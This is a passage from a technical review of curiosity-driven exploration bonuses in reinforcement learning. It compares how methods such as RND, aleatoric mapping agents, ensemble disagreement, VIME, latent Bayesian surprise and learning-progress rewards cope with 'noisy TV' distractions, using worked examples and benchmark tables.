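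To test the bonus alone, Pecháč and colleagues recorded 2,700 frames of Montezuma's Revenge, trained each method on the earlier frames and measured its error on later ones. RND's error fell towards zero even on frames it had not yet been trained on. SND's error stayed high on those frames and peaked when a new room appeared.

In full training runs on Atari games, agents received a reward of 1 each time the score rose. On Montezuma's Revenge, they collected an average of 5.3 per episode with RND and between 7.8 and 8.9 with the three versions of SND. On Caveflyer, a game from the separate Procgen collection, RND collected nothing and SND collected between 7.3 and 11.1. On the Atari game Gravitar, however, RND beat two of the three SND versions.

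No method earned any reward on Pitfall!. Pecháč and colleagues attribute this to creatures that blink or move at random in rooms that otherwise look alike. Each arrangement of the creatures is a new input, so the bonus fell very slowly. Training the target network could make this worse. Adding pixel noise during training makes the network ignore faint speckle, but training still treats two frames of full static as different and pushes their outputs apart.

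Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, want the bonus to fade at a known rate. They add randomness to the target on purpose. Each time the agent visits a state s, the program draws the target from a normal distribution with a fixed mean μ(s) and variance σ². After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from the mean is

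σ²/n

The reward is the squared distance between the predictor's output and μ(s), averaged over the output numbers. With σ = 1 and an ideal predictor, the reward averages 1 after one visit, 0.25 after four and 0.01 after a hundred. The Coin Flip Network of Lobel and colleagues works the same way, but with coin flips instead of normal draws. With σ = 0, the method becomes ordinary RND.

Real predictors are imperfect, so Fang and colleagues bound the reward by σ²/n plus a term for how far the predictor is from the best one. Their derivation treats the predictor as independent of the draws it trained on. Without that assumption, the bound needs an extra factor of 2. The reward also shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the standard count bonus, though taking its square root would make the rates match.

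The method scored higher than RND on Montezuma's Revenge (8,239 against 5,494) and Private Eye (11,223 against 3,318), with five runs each, but only slightly higher on Gravitar. None of the twelve tasks in this comparison included a noisy TV. The theory gives little reason to expect the method to handle one, because each frame of static counts as a first visit unless the predictor generalises.

### Pulling neighbouring frames together

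Ermolov and Sebe use time to separate noise from the rest of the scene. Their encoder turns each frame into a code of 32 numbers and is trained to give similar codes to frames one or two steps apart. To keep the encoder from simply giving every frame the same code, a further step rescales the codes in each batch so that every number varies by the same amount and no two numbers are correlated. A network with a memory, called the latent world model, predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and its squared error is the reward.

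They describe a TV that shows random images. Neighbouring frames have nothing in common, so training should draw all their codes towards the same average, which is easy to predict. This is a thought experiment, and they report no run with a TV.

The argument works for static but is weaker for a TV that changes only occasionally. Suppose a code number has a variance of 1 and a correlation of c between neighbouring frames. The average squared distance between neighbours is then 2(1 − c). A number that describes one frame of static has c = 0, so it adds 2 to the loss. If the TV instead switches to a random picture once every 20 steps on average, a number that describes the picture has c = 0.95 and adds only 0.1. The encoder may well keep this number, and the forward prediction would then fail at each switch. An agent that presses the button at every step would turn the pictures into fast noise,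 which the encoder should learn to drop, but an agent that presses it occasionally could keep earning a bonus.

Ermolov and Sebe's method beat earlier bonuses on four of six Atari games after 50 million frames of training. It scored 2,276 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 377 for RND and 161 for ICM, but did worse than both on Freeway and Solaris. They took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods with their own learning algorithm, so some of the gap may come from that algorithm. The tests within their own system are more convincing, although each variant was run only once. Replacing the learned codes with random features lowered the score on Montezuma's Revenge to 0, and removing the memory lowered it to 397.

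### Noisy codes in a VAE

*A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* combines inverse-dynamics features with a VAE. Its method, TeCLE, uses the VAE's error in reconstructing the features of the next frame as the reward. The encoder receives that frame, so TeCLE doesn't have to predict which picture the TV will show.

TeCLE also changes the random noise ε in the VAE's code, z = μ + σε. An ordinary VAE draws ε independently at each step, which gives white noise. TeCLE can instead use red noise, which drifts slowly, or blue noise, which tends to swing back and forth. The researchers expected blue noise to help near a TV because a constantly fluctuating reconstruction would make the agent less sensitive to new states.

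TeCLE was tested directly against action-triggered noise in MiniGrid, where choosing the action "done" added noise to the view. In the 8-by-8 DoorKey task, TeCLE learned to reach the goal, while ICM, RND and an agent with no bonus did not.

The evidence for coloured noise is much weaker. The table gives average returns for two tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Blue | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
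| DoorKey with TV | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| DoorKey without TV | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Dynamic Obstacles with TV | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic Obstacles without TV | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

With the TV, blue noise was best in DoorKey and worst in Dynamic Obstacles. It has no general advantage across the eleven environments with a noise source, where the averages are 0.59 for blue, 0.60 for white and 0.62 for red. With white noise, the return in Dynamic Obstacles is three times as high when a TV is added, but this is probably luck because each figure is an average of only three runs.

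### What else the filter removes

Every filter relies on a rule for identifying noise, and useful things can fit that rule too. Inverse-dynamics features treat anything that doesn't help identify the agent's last action as noise. If a lever opens a gate twenty steps later, the gate's opening doesn't help identify the action the agent has just taken, so the encoder may leave out the gate. Giving neighbouring frames similar features treats fast changes as noise, which could remove a warning light that flashes for a single frame. Random features can miss small objects, such as a key in a large room.

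The agent's policy still receives the full observation, including what the filter removes, so the agent can learn to use the gate once it has found a reward behind it. But it gets no bonus for noticing that the gate has opened, and in a task with sparse reward, it may never find that reward.

Better training can't always teach a filter to separate useful observations from noise. Suppose a screen near the entrance shows four random digits in each episode, and these digits open a safe in the last room. A second screen shows four random digits that do nothing. The two screens look the same and are equally unpredictable, so a filter that judges them by appearance and predictability has to keep both or drop both. Only the reward in the safe distinguishes them, and the agent needs a bonus because it hasn't found that reward yet.

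## Can the agent separate what it could learn from noise?

A filter removes noise by a rule fixed in advance, and the rule can remove useful things too. The agent can instead model everything and estimate how much of its prediction error more data would remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard result that splits a forward model's expected squared error into three parts:

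error = noise + bias + variance

The noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. The variance is how much the prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample of experience. The bias is the squared error that would remain after averaging the predictions from all such samples, for example because the model is too simple.

Suppose a button sets a dial to a random number with a variance of 4, and the model predicts the average of the n results so far. The noise is 4, the bias is 0 and the prediction's variance is 4/n. As n rises from 4 to 400, the total error falls from 5 to 4.01, while the prediction's variance falls from 1 to 0.01. A bonus equal to that variance would fade, but the agent observes only the total error.

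### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. In their aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs), the forward model has two outputs, a predicted next state μ̂ and a predicted variance σ̂² for each number in that state. The reward is

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η·Σσ̂²

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the state and η sets the weight of the subtraction.

Suppose the model correctly predicts 10 for the dial and η = 1. If the variance output is still 1, the average reward per press is 4 − 1 = 3. Once the variance output has learned the correct value, 4, the average reward is 4 − 4 = 0. The reward still varies between presses, since a result of 13 gives 9 − 4 = 5 and a result of 10 gives −4, but the agent gains nothing on average by pressing repeatedly. With η = 2, the average is −4, so the agent has a reason to avoid the dial.

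Both outputs train on the same loss, which for each number is

(s′ − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ·log σ̂²

The division reduces the penalty for errors where the model predicts a large variance, and the logarithm keeps the model from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals that average divided by λ. With λ = 1, the variance output for the dial therefore settles at 4.

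#### Tests with digits, mazes and games

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) introduced a common first test, the noisy MNIST task, which uses images of handwritten digits. The model receives an image of a 0 or a 1 and predicts the image that follows. Another 0 follows each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 follows each 1. After enough training, a good bonus should be about equal for the two. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a version in which the identical image follows each 0. The ordinary squared error stayed much higher after a 1, whereas the AMA reward became equal for both. But the test checks only whether the reward for noise fades and not whether the reward for learnable things survives, so a method that gave no bonus for anything would also pass.

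The team's expanded paper, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, includes tests with agents in MiniGrid mazes of four and six rooms, where choosing the action "done" replaced about half of the next observation with random values. With this noise, an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states, and RND also did badly. The AMA explored almost as well as it did without the noise.

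That result depends on λ. The team used λ = 0.1 in MiniGrid because the network otherwise predicted too little variance. In a separate check with η = 1, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it at λ = 0.1, compared with 85 and 5 at λ = 1, and 44 and 3 at λ = 10. The formula for the lowest loss suggests why. For the dial, λ = 10 would give a predicted variance of 0.4 and leave a reward of 3.6 per press, while λ = 0.1 would give a predicted variance of 40 and a reward of −36. The researchers clipped negative rewards to zero in MiniGrid, which limits the damage from such overestimates. Of these three values, 0.1 was the best in MiniGrid with and without the noise, but in *Super Mario Bros.*, λ = 10 gave the best result of five settings without noise and the worst with it.

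In tests on *Super Mario Bros.* and the Atari game *Space Invaders*, an added action replaced the next frame with random CIFAR-10 photographs. With this noise, the AMA did far better than ICM, RND and an ordinary pixel-based bonus. Without it, ICM and RND did better than the AMA, which predicts raw pixels.

The researchers also found an unintended noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with ICM's bonus ends up driving in and out and dropping dynamite, whose explosions are also hard to predict. Adding a variance output to ICM's forward model fixed this. Of the five runs of the pixel-based AMA, two explored well, two explored extremely well and one nearly stopped exploring. Some of these agents learned that the police don't chase the car if it doesn't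 rob any banks.

#### When the variance absorbs learnable error

The variance output trains on the model's errors, whatever their cause. Suppose a second dial follows an exact rule that the model hasn't learned yet, so the model's predictions are either 2 too high or 2 too low. The average squared error is 4, as it was for the random dial, so the variance output again learns to predict 4. The reward falls to zero, even though the model would have learned the rule with more training.

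The loss makes this worse because it divides the squared error by the predicted variance. When that variance rises from 1 to 4, the same error corrects the predicted mean only a quarter as much. If the model learns the mean faster than the variance, the agent masters the dial before leaving. Otherwise, it leaves first and stops collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from what the agent could learn. They add that variance estimates become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so the reward may be least accurate in new rooms, where the agent needs it most. They ran no test in which a predictable but slow-to-learn object competed with noise for the agent's attention.

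### Comparing several models

Pathak and colleagues estimate the variance part of the error directly. They train five forward models that start from different random weights, each on its own random resample of the agent's experience. The reward is the spread of their predictions:

r = average over models of ‖prediction − mean prediction‖²

For the random dial, each of the five models predicts roughly the average of the results in its resample, and these averages differ by chance. The expected reward after n presses is about 3.2/n, or 0.32 after ten presses and 0.003 after a thousand. The models never learn to predict the dial, but the reward disappears as they all settle on 10. The same holds for things that are predictable in principle but too complicated for the models, such as Pathak and colleagues' example of a robot arm shaking a bunch of keys. If all the models settle on the same imprecise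 prediction, the agent gets no reward for shaking the keys.

On the noisy MNIST task, the disagreement reward fell almost to zero after either digit. Another test used a copy of Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze with a TV. Disagreement matched the prediction-error bonus when there was no TV and did better when there was one. It also did better on Atari games with sticky actions.

Because the reward depends only on the models' predictions, the agent can compute it before acting. If the models are neural networks, the agent can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and use this to adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. A real robot arm trained this way touched objects it had never seen in 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movement and 1% for an arm trained on prediction errors by ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison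 with the 1% arm changes both the bonus and the learning method, so the improvement can't be attributed to disagreement alone.

#### Models that predict probabilities

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, compare whole probability distributions instead of single predictions. Each model in their method, MAX, gives a distribution over next states, and the value of trying action a in state s is

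u(s,a) = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is the entropy. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, equals the information the agent expects to gain about which model is right.

Suppose an agent has two models that predict which room is behind a door. If one model gives the kitchen probability 1 and the other gives the bedroom probability 1, their average prediction is half and half, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the expected information gain from opening the door is 0.69 nats. If the door instead leads to either room with equal probability and both models have learned this, each prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and so does the average, so the expected information gain is zero.

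The agent uses the models to plan a route to states where their predictions disagree, so it doesn't have to reach those states by chance first. Shyam and colleagues tested this method, called MAX, on a chain of 50 states where the actions for left and right were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes. Two other methods, which reward novelty only after the agent finds it, had covered 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes. When the outcomes at one end of the chain were random, MAX slowed down but still explored the chain.

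MAX treats the value of each transition as fixed while it plans. In the chain, it therefore sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states, even though the first visit would have removed most of the uncertainty.

#### Cost and failure

Each additional model needs more memory and computing time. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, the disagreement ensemble had ten times as many parameters as ICM's single forward model. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) proposed a method inspired by *Model-Based Active Exploration* (MAX) and compared the two. Its experiments used 32 models for MAX, and with fewer models MAX performed clearly worse than the new method.

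Dropout imitates an ensemble of networks with less compute by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Pathak and colleagues found that it did worse than a real ensemble on the sticky-action games. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) tries both dropout and the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network.

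*Curiosity in Hindsight* warns that large models in an ensemble often converge to the same outputs too early, which would remove the bonus from places the agent has hardly explored.

An ensemble can also fail because its models never agree. The argument about the dial holds only if the models receive the same input before every press. When the agent faces a TV showing static, the input includes the current frame, which no model has trained on. Five networks that agree on familiar frames may still respond differently to a new one. This fits the results of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Disagreement worked despite the noise in their small MiniGrid mazes but failed in the video games with random photographs, and it did even worse in *Super Mario Bros.* when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that ensembles break down when the trap contains many new states.

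### Measuring how much the model changes

An agent can also reward itself for information gain, the change that an observation makes to its beliefs about the environment. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use a Bayesian neural network as the forward model. Such a network has a probability distribution over each of its weights instead of a single value. Ideally, the reward for a transition would be

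r = KL(p(θ|history, a, s′)‖p(θ|history))

where θ stands for all the weights. This is Bayesian surprise in the original sense, because each belief builds on all earlier observations. The KL bonus of Klissarov and colleagues lacked this property, since its prior never changed.

The dial shows how the reward fades. Suppose the model knows that the results have a variance of 4, and only the mean is uncertain. After n presses, its belief about the mean has a variance of 4/n, and the average information gain from one more press is

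½ ln(1 + 1/n)

This gain is 0.35 nats for the second press and 0.005 for the 101st. The variance of 4 cancels out, so a dial with a higher variance gives no larger gain. The gain shrinks roughly as 1/(2n), which is within the 1/N̂ bound that Bellemare and colleagues proved for density models.

Static on a 42-by-42 screen is like 1,764 dials at once if the model learns a separate mean for every pixel. The information gain from the nth frame is about 882/n nats, so the thousandth frame still gives 0.88 nats, more than the second press of the single dial. The reward for watching static eventually fades, but the agent first receives a large reward for learning the average brightness of every pixel.

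#### The approximations in VIME

The exact beliefs are out of reach for a neural network, so VIME replaces them with an independent normal distribution for each weight. The reward becomes

r = KL(q(θ; φ′)‖q(θ; φ))

where φ contains the means and standard deviations of all the weights before the update, and φ′ contains them afterwards. This ignores any connection between weights, such as two weights that are uncertain separately but have a well-known sum.

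A full update for every transition would be slow, so VIME estimates the KL divergence from a single step. The part that comes from the means is proportional to

Σ σᵢ²gᵢ²

where σᵢ is the uncertainty about weight i and gᵢ is how strongly this transition pulls on its mean. A random outcome keeps pulling, because it keeps differing from the prediction. The reward for noise therefore fades only if the uncertainties σᵢ keep shrinking. Houthooft and colleagues train the network on a store of recent transitions, which holds 100,000 in most tasks. Once the store is full, the amount of evidence stops growing, so the uncertainties may level off.

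Each reward is also divided by a typical value from recent episodes, so the rewards stay the same if the information gain falls tenfold everywhere. But if it falls everywhere except at a source of noise, the noise becomes more attractive to the agent.

VIME worked well on robot and balancing tasks with very sparse reward, such as driving a weak car out of a valley. It succeeded in most of its ten runs. An agent that explored with random movements almost never reached the goal, and one rewarded for the same network's prediction errors also did badly. Houthooft and colleagues didn't test VIME with a noisy TV.

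In *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018) reduced the computation by predicting features that the agent had already learned for estimating returns. On a walking task, this needed about half as many multiplications as VIME. The agents generally did slightly better, but each task had only three runs.

### Moving the calculation to a code

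Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, avoid distributions over weights altogether. Their model is a VAE that predicts the next state and, like the VDM of Bai and colleagues, has a learned prior network and a posterior network that also receives the outcome. VDM's reward is an estimate of the whole surprisal, whereas latent Bayesian surprise (LBS) uses only the KL term:

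r = KL(q(z|s,a,s′)‖p(z|s,a))

One pass through the networks is enough to compute it, with no trial update and no ensemble.

The saving changes what the reward measures. In VIME, the agent gains information about how the environment works, and this runs out. In LBS, it gains information about the code for one particular outcome, and a random outcome can supply that forever. Whether it does depends on what the code describes. Suppose the decoder assumes that results scatter around its output with a variance of D. For the random dial, the best simple model of this kind has an average KL term of

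½ ln(4/D)

when D is below 4, and zero otherwise. If D is 1, the code describes part of each result and the agent earns 0.69 nats per press, however long it has practised. If D is 4, the decoder attributes the whole scatter to noise, the code leaves it out and the agent earns nothing.

Mazzaglia and colleagues rewrite the reward as a cross-entropy minus the entropy of the posterior, and argue that the subtraction steers the agent away from random states. But the posterior network takes the outcome as input, so it can encode even an unpredictable outcome precisely, which leaves little entropy to subtract.

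#### Tests with noise

The researchers changed the noisy MNIST task so that a 1 follows each 0, and divided the reward after a 1 by the reward after a 0. The ratio approached 1 for LBS and for disagreement but stayed higher for ICM and RND. RND scores only the new image, so its ratio may have stayed higher mainly because the eight digits that can follow a 1 take longer to learn than the single digit that follows a 0, rather than because the digit after a 1 is unpredictable.

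A second test used the car in the valley. The researchers added a number to the observation, and a control that redraws that number at random between −1 and 1. In the "frozen" version, the car stops while the agent uses this control, then resumes at its old speed. In the "rolling" version, the car keeps moving with the engine off. The agents received no extrinsic reward. The table shows the percentage of possible positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over eight runs.

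| Method | No noise | Frozen | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBS | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| RND | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| ICM | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

The three methods based on information gain or disagreement kept most of their coverage, while ICM and RND lost more than half of theirs. This is the clearest direct evidence that VIME tolerates noise despite its approximations.

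This test is fairly easy for LBS. The extra number has a variance of only 1/3, so a decoder that assumes a variance of 1 would leave it out of the code. Mazzaglia and colleagues also trained LBS on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, where it had the best average score in five of the nine, but they didn't add noise to those games, so how it would respond to a screen full of static is unknown.

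### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* explains a bonus that rewards only what the agent can't account for even in hindsight, using a bet on a die as an example. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that, the loss follows from the rules of the game.

A network called the generator receives the state, the action and the next state, and produces a code z. A second network has to reconstruct the next state from the state, the action and the code. The reward is

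r = (1/λ)·‖s′ − reconstruction‖² + log[p(z|s,a)/p(z)]

The first term is the reconstruction error. If the generator copied the next state into the code, this error would be zero from the start and the agent would have no reason to explore. The second term prevents this. It is positive, on average, when the code contains any information about the state and action, so the generator learns to leave out whatever the agent could have predicted from them.

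For a TV with ten pictures, a suitable code is the number of the picture. This number is independent of the state and the action, and it lets the second network reconstruct the screen perfectly. Once the networks have learned this code, the agent gets no novelty reward for watching the TV. In an unexplored room, the error stays high because the second network hasn't yet learned how the state and action affect what comes next, and no permitted code can supply that information.

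If λ is small enough, the reward is provably never less than the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the model, which is the learnable part of the surprisal. The reward also falls to zero when the networks reach their best settings, provided they can represent the environment. An AMA has no such guarantee, since its reward can reach zero too early.

In practice, a third network estimates the second term by distinguishing the real code from codes taken from other moments. With K codes, the estimate can't exceed ln K, or 4.6 nats for K = 100. If a code leaks more than this, the penalty is too small and the proof doesn't apply. The code also has to be large enough to hold all the randomness. In the experiments it had 256 numbers. The networks reconstructed learned features instead of pixels.

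The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore, an earlier bonus based on errors in predicting learned features. In a small maze, they tested blocks that moved at random, occasional random pixels, and random pixels that appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. In the third case, BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose to do nothing, and RND also did much worse. The version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise.

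The main result is that on Montezuma's Revenge, with sticky actions and no extrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the protection against noise did not reduce performance there. Each of these results is an average of three runs. Hindsight also improved the score in the large majority of the ten hardest Atari games with sticky actions, but each game had only one run.

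### Remembering earlier surprises

*Beyond Surprise* takes an existing bonus, such as RND or ICM, and changes how the agent uses the prediction errors. Each error is a list of numbers, the difference between the model's prediction and its target. Most methods use only the error's size. The paper's method, surprise memory, also uses the error's pattern, and rewards the agent for errors unlike its earlier ones.

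The memory has two parts. One stores the last 128 errors of the current episode and blends them into the closest match it can find for the new error. The other is an autoencoder that trains on errors from all episodes. It receives the new error u together with the match m and tries to reproduce both:

r = ‖autoencoder(m, u) − (m, u)‖

If the agent keeps making the same large error, for instance because a spider in a dark room moves unpredictably, the autoencoder learns the pattern and the reward fades.

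Static doesn't repeat, so its prediction errors have no pattern to learn. The researchers conjecture that the autoencoder learns to copy these errors instead. They argue that errors are easier to copy than the images themselves because errors vary less, and they prove that errors never vary more. Pure static lacks this advantage because the best prediction is the same every time, so the errors vary exactly as much as the images do. An autoencoder that could copy any error would also give no reward for new rooms.

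In the 3D maze where the agent carries a TV, RND with surprise memory reached an average return of 0.90. This was about 25% higher than RND alone, but only slightly higher than the 0.85 of an agent with no bonus. An agent using disagreement did worse than the one with no bonus. Surprise memory weakened the attraction of noise without removing it, because noise received less intrinsic reward than under RND alone but still the most of the moments the researchers examined.

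The gains were larger in tasks without a TV. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the memory raised RND's score from 2,475 to 5,187. In runs of 200 million frames, it added about 7% to the training time. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles, the memory raised RND's average return from −0.14 to 0.71. It didn't help ICM in a task with a key and a door, where the return was about 0.05 with or without the memory.

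### What each method assumes about the noise

| Method | Noise stops paying if … | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric mapping | the variance output matches the noise | It also matches errors that the model could still correct |
| Disagreement, MAX | all models settle on the same prediction | They differ on each new frame of static |
| VIME | the uncertainty about the weights keeps shrinking | The approximate uncertainty levels off |
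| LBS | the code leaves the noise out | The code describes the random outcome |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | the code holds all of the noise and nothing predictable | The code is too small, or leaks |
| Surprise memory | the autoencoder can reproduce the errors | Errors from static are always new |

LBS and Curiosity in Hindsight use similar networks, but a code that identifies each picture on the TV produces a permanent reward under LBS and no reward under Curiosity in Hindsight. A designer therefore can't judge a code without knowing which reward will be computed from it.

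What counts as noise also depends on the model. The traffic light that changes every 40 steps is random to any model that receives only the current frame. An AMA's variance output comes to account for the changes, and the models in an ensemble all come to predict a change with probability 1/40. In both cases, the reward fades and the agent moves on. It avoids the trap, but it also loses its incentive to gather data from which a model with a memory could learn the timing.

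The four random digits that open a safe are a harder case, because the agent needs to read them in every episode. Once it has learned that the digits are random, more practice won't make the next episode's digits any easier to predict. Bonuses based on an accurate variance estimate, an ensemble whose members agree, or exact information gain about the dynamics then give the agent no reward for reading them. If LBS's code described the digits, LBS would keep rewarding the agent for reading them, but it would give the same reward for reading the screen whose digits do nothing.

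## Can the agent be rewarded for improving its predictions?

Disagreement and information gain measure what a model doesn't know yet, which takes several networks or a distribution over weights. An agent can get by with less if it keeps track of its own errors. If training improves its predictions about a room, the room had something to teach. The reward is then the learning progress:

progress = error before an update − error after it

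An agent rewarded for improving its predictions, or for "learning progress", can't keep earning reward from noise, because its errors there can stay large forever without continuing to shrink. Prediction gain, the quantity behind pseudo-counts, is learning progress for a density model. Most other methods measure the learning progress of a forward model.

### Three error curves

Suppose the agent can look at a corridor it has mastered, a machine whose turning wheels it could learn to predict, or a TV showing static. Its prediction error is the sum of squared errors over the 1,764 pixels of a frame. For the corridor, the error stays at 1. For the machine, it starts at 100 and falls by 20% with each update. For static, it starts at 239 and falls towards 189 as the model learns that mid-grey is the best guess. The part above 189 halves with each update, but the remaining 189 never goes away.

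The table gives the error after each update, with the progress made in that update in brackets.

| Update | Corridor | Machine | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0) | 80 (20) | 214 (25) |
| 2 | 1 (0) | 64 (16) | 201.5 (12.5) |
| 5 | 1 (0) | 33 (8.2) | 190.6 (1.6) |
| 10 | 1 (0) | 11 (2.7) | 189.0 (0.05) |
| 20 | 1 (0) | 1.2 (0.3) | 189.0 (0) |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would always choose static, while one rewarded for reducing that error prefers static for one update and then switches to the machine. If the second agent receives one reward per update, it can earn at most 50 in total from static, because the rewards add up to the starting error minus the final error.

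The agent has to measure both errors on outcomes the model hasn't trained on. For example, the dial's random results have a variance of 4. If the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result, its average squared error on that result falls from 4.2 to 3.4, however long it has already trained. The model seems to improve by 0.8 per press, but the next result is no easier to predict.

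### From a confidence network to regions

Schmidhuber's 1991 system estimated progress with a second network, the confidence network, which learned to predict the world model's error. Both networks trained after each step, and the agent's reward was the drop in predicted error. In a test world with 100 states, some of the world's reactions to the agent were random and others followed a rule. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

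Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that comparing prediction errors just before and just after a single experience depends too much on chance. Averaging over recent errors helps, but it creates false progress when the agent changes activity. If the agent walks from the static to the corridor, its recent error drops from 189 to 1, although it has learned nothing. A reward based on that drop would encourage the agent to keep switching between the two.

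Their robot therefore compares only similar situations. It divides the space of sensor readings and actions into regions, and splits any region that contains too many examples in two. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Progress is how far a region's average error has fallen since 15 predictions earlier, where each average typically covers about 25 predictions.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responds to sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Others stopped the toy, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. The remaining sounds made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which were the easiest to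 predict, then moved on to those that stopped it. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

This robot had only one sensor reading and three motor settings, and a single split on sound frequency nearly separated the random zone from the rest. Images are harder to divide this way because no single pixel distinguishes a TV from a machine.

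### Progress instead of a visit threshold

*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) connects learning progress to visit counts. It starts from R-MAX, an algorithm for small environments that assumes the highest possible reward for any action it has tried fewer than m times. The designer has to fix m in advance, although noisy actions need more tries than predictable ones.

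A threshold on the average surprisal wouldn't work, because it includes the entropy of the outcome, which the agent doesn't know. The entropy is the same before and after learning, however, so it cancels from the difference. Lopes and colleagues estimate the surprisal with all n results of an action and again without the last k. To avoid testing the model on its own training data, they predict each result from the others. Their estimate of progress is

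ζ̂ = surprisal without the last k results − surprisal with all n

For a TV with ten equally likely pictures, the avoidable part of the surprisal is roughly 4.5/n after n results. If progress is measured over the last ten results (k = 10), its expected value is about 0.005 after 100 results and 0.00005 after 1,000. Lopes and colleagues prove that progress shrinks as 1/n², much faster than the standard count bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n. One of their algorithms therefore gives a bonus of β/(1 + 1/√ζ), where ζ is the progress. This bonus shrinks only as 1/n, like the one Kolter and Ng proposed.

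The difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either of them. As a precaution, ζ includes a margin for chance:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

where ν is the variance of the individual surprisals. They prove that, in a small environment that doesn't change, the modified R-MAX needs only a limited number of steps to come close to the best behaviour. In their experiments, their algorithms also coped with changing environments and with wrong assumptions about the noise.

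But the margin doesn't shrink to zero for every kind of noise. Suppose a door leads to the kitchen 90% of the time and to the bedroom otherwise. The two surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so ζ never falls below about 0.66α. A margin based on the uncertainty of the average would be 0.66α/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The TV with ten pictures doesn't have this problem, because all its surprisals are equal.

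### A running average of old models

With neural networks, a designer can save an old copy of the forward model and compare its error with that of the current one. δ-Progress uses the copy from δ updates ago, so it has to store every copy in between. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) found it impractical to store more than three copies. With δ = 1, the old and new models were often too similar to give a useful signal.

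Their alternative, γ-Progress, needs just one old model, whose weights are a running average of all past ones. After each update, the old weights change to

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

With their setting of γ = 0.9995, the average reaches back about 2,000 updates. A longer memory makes slow progress easier to detect, but it also means the agent keeps being rewarded for progress that has ended. If the model learns to predict the machine in 20 updates, the average still consists mostly of poor models for many hundreds more.

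Averaging also gives the agent a slight reason to leave. The dial model moves a tenth of the way towards each result, so it never settles exactly on 10, and its average squared error is about 4.2. The model's running average stays very close to 10 and has an error of about 4.0. The reward for pressing is therefore about −0.2.

Kim and colleagues put an agent in the middle of a simulated room, where it could turn to look around but could see only one behaviour at a time. In the mixed room, one corner contained a still object, one an object moving back and forth, one an object moving at random, and one a lifelike behaviour, such as one ball chasing another. In the noisy room, three corners contained random motion. The table shows the final forward model's accuracy as a multiple of that achieved by an agent that looked around at random. The last column counts the lifelike behaviours, out of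 eight, for which noise captured the agent's attention in the noisy room.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixation on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 |

The γ-Progress agent typically watched the lifelike object early on, but less once it could predict the object's behavior. For disagreement, Kim and colleagues observed that their three models didn't settle on one prediction for the random motion, which contradicts the simple argument that all models settle on the average.

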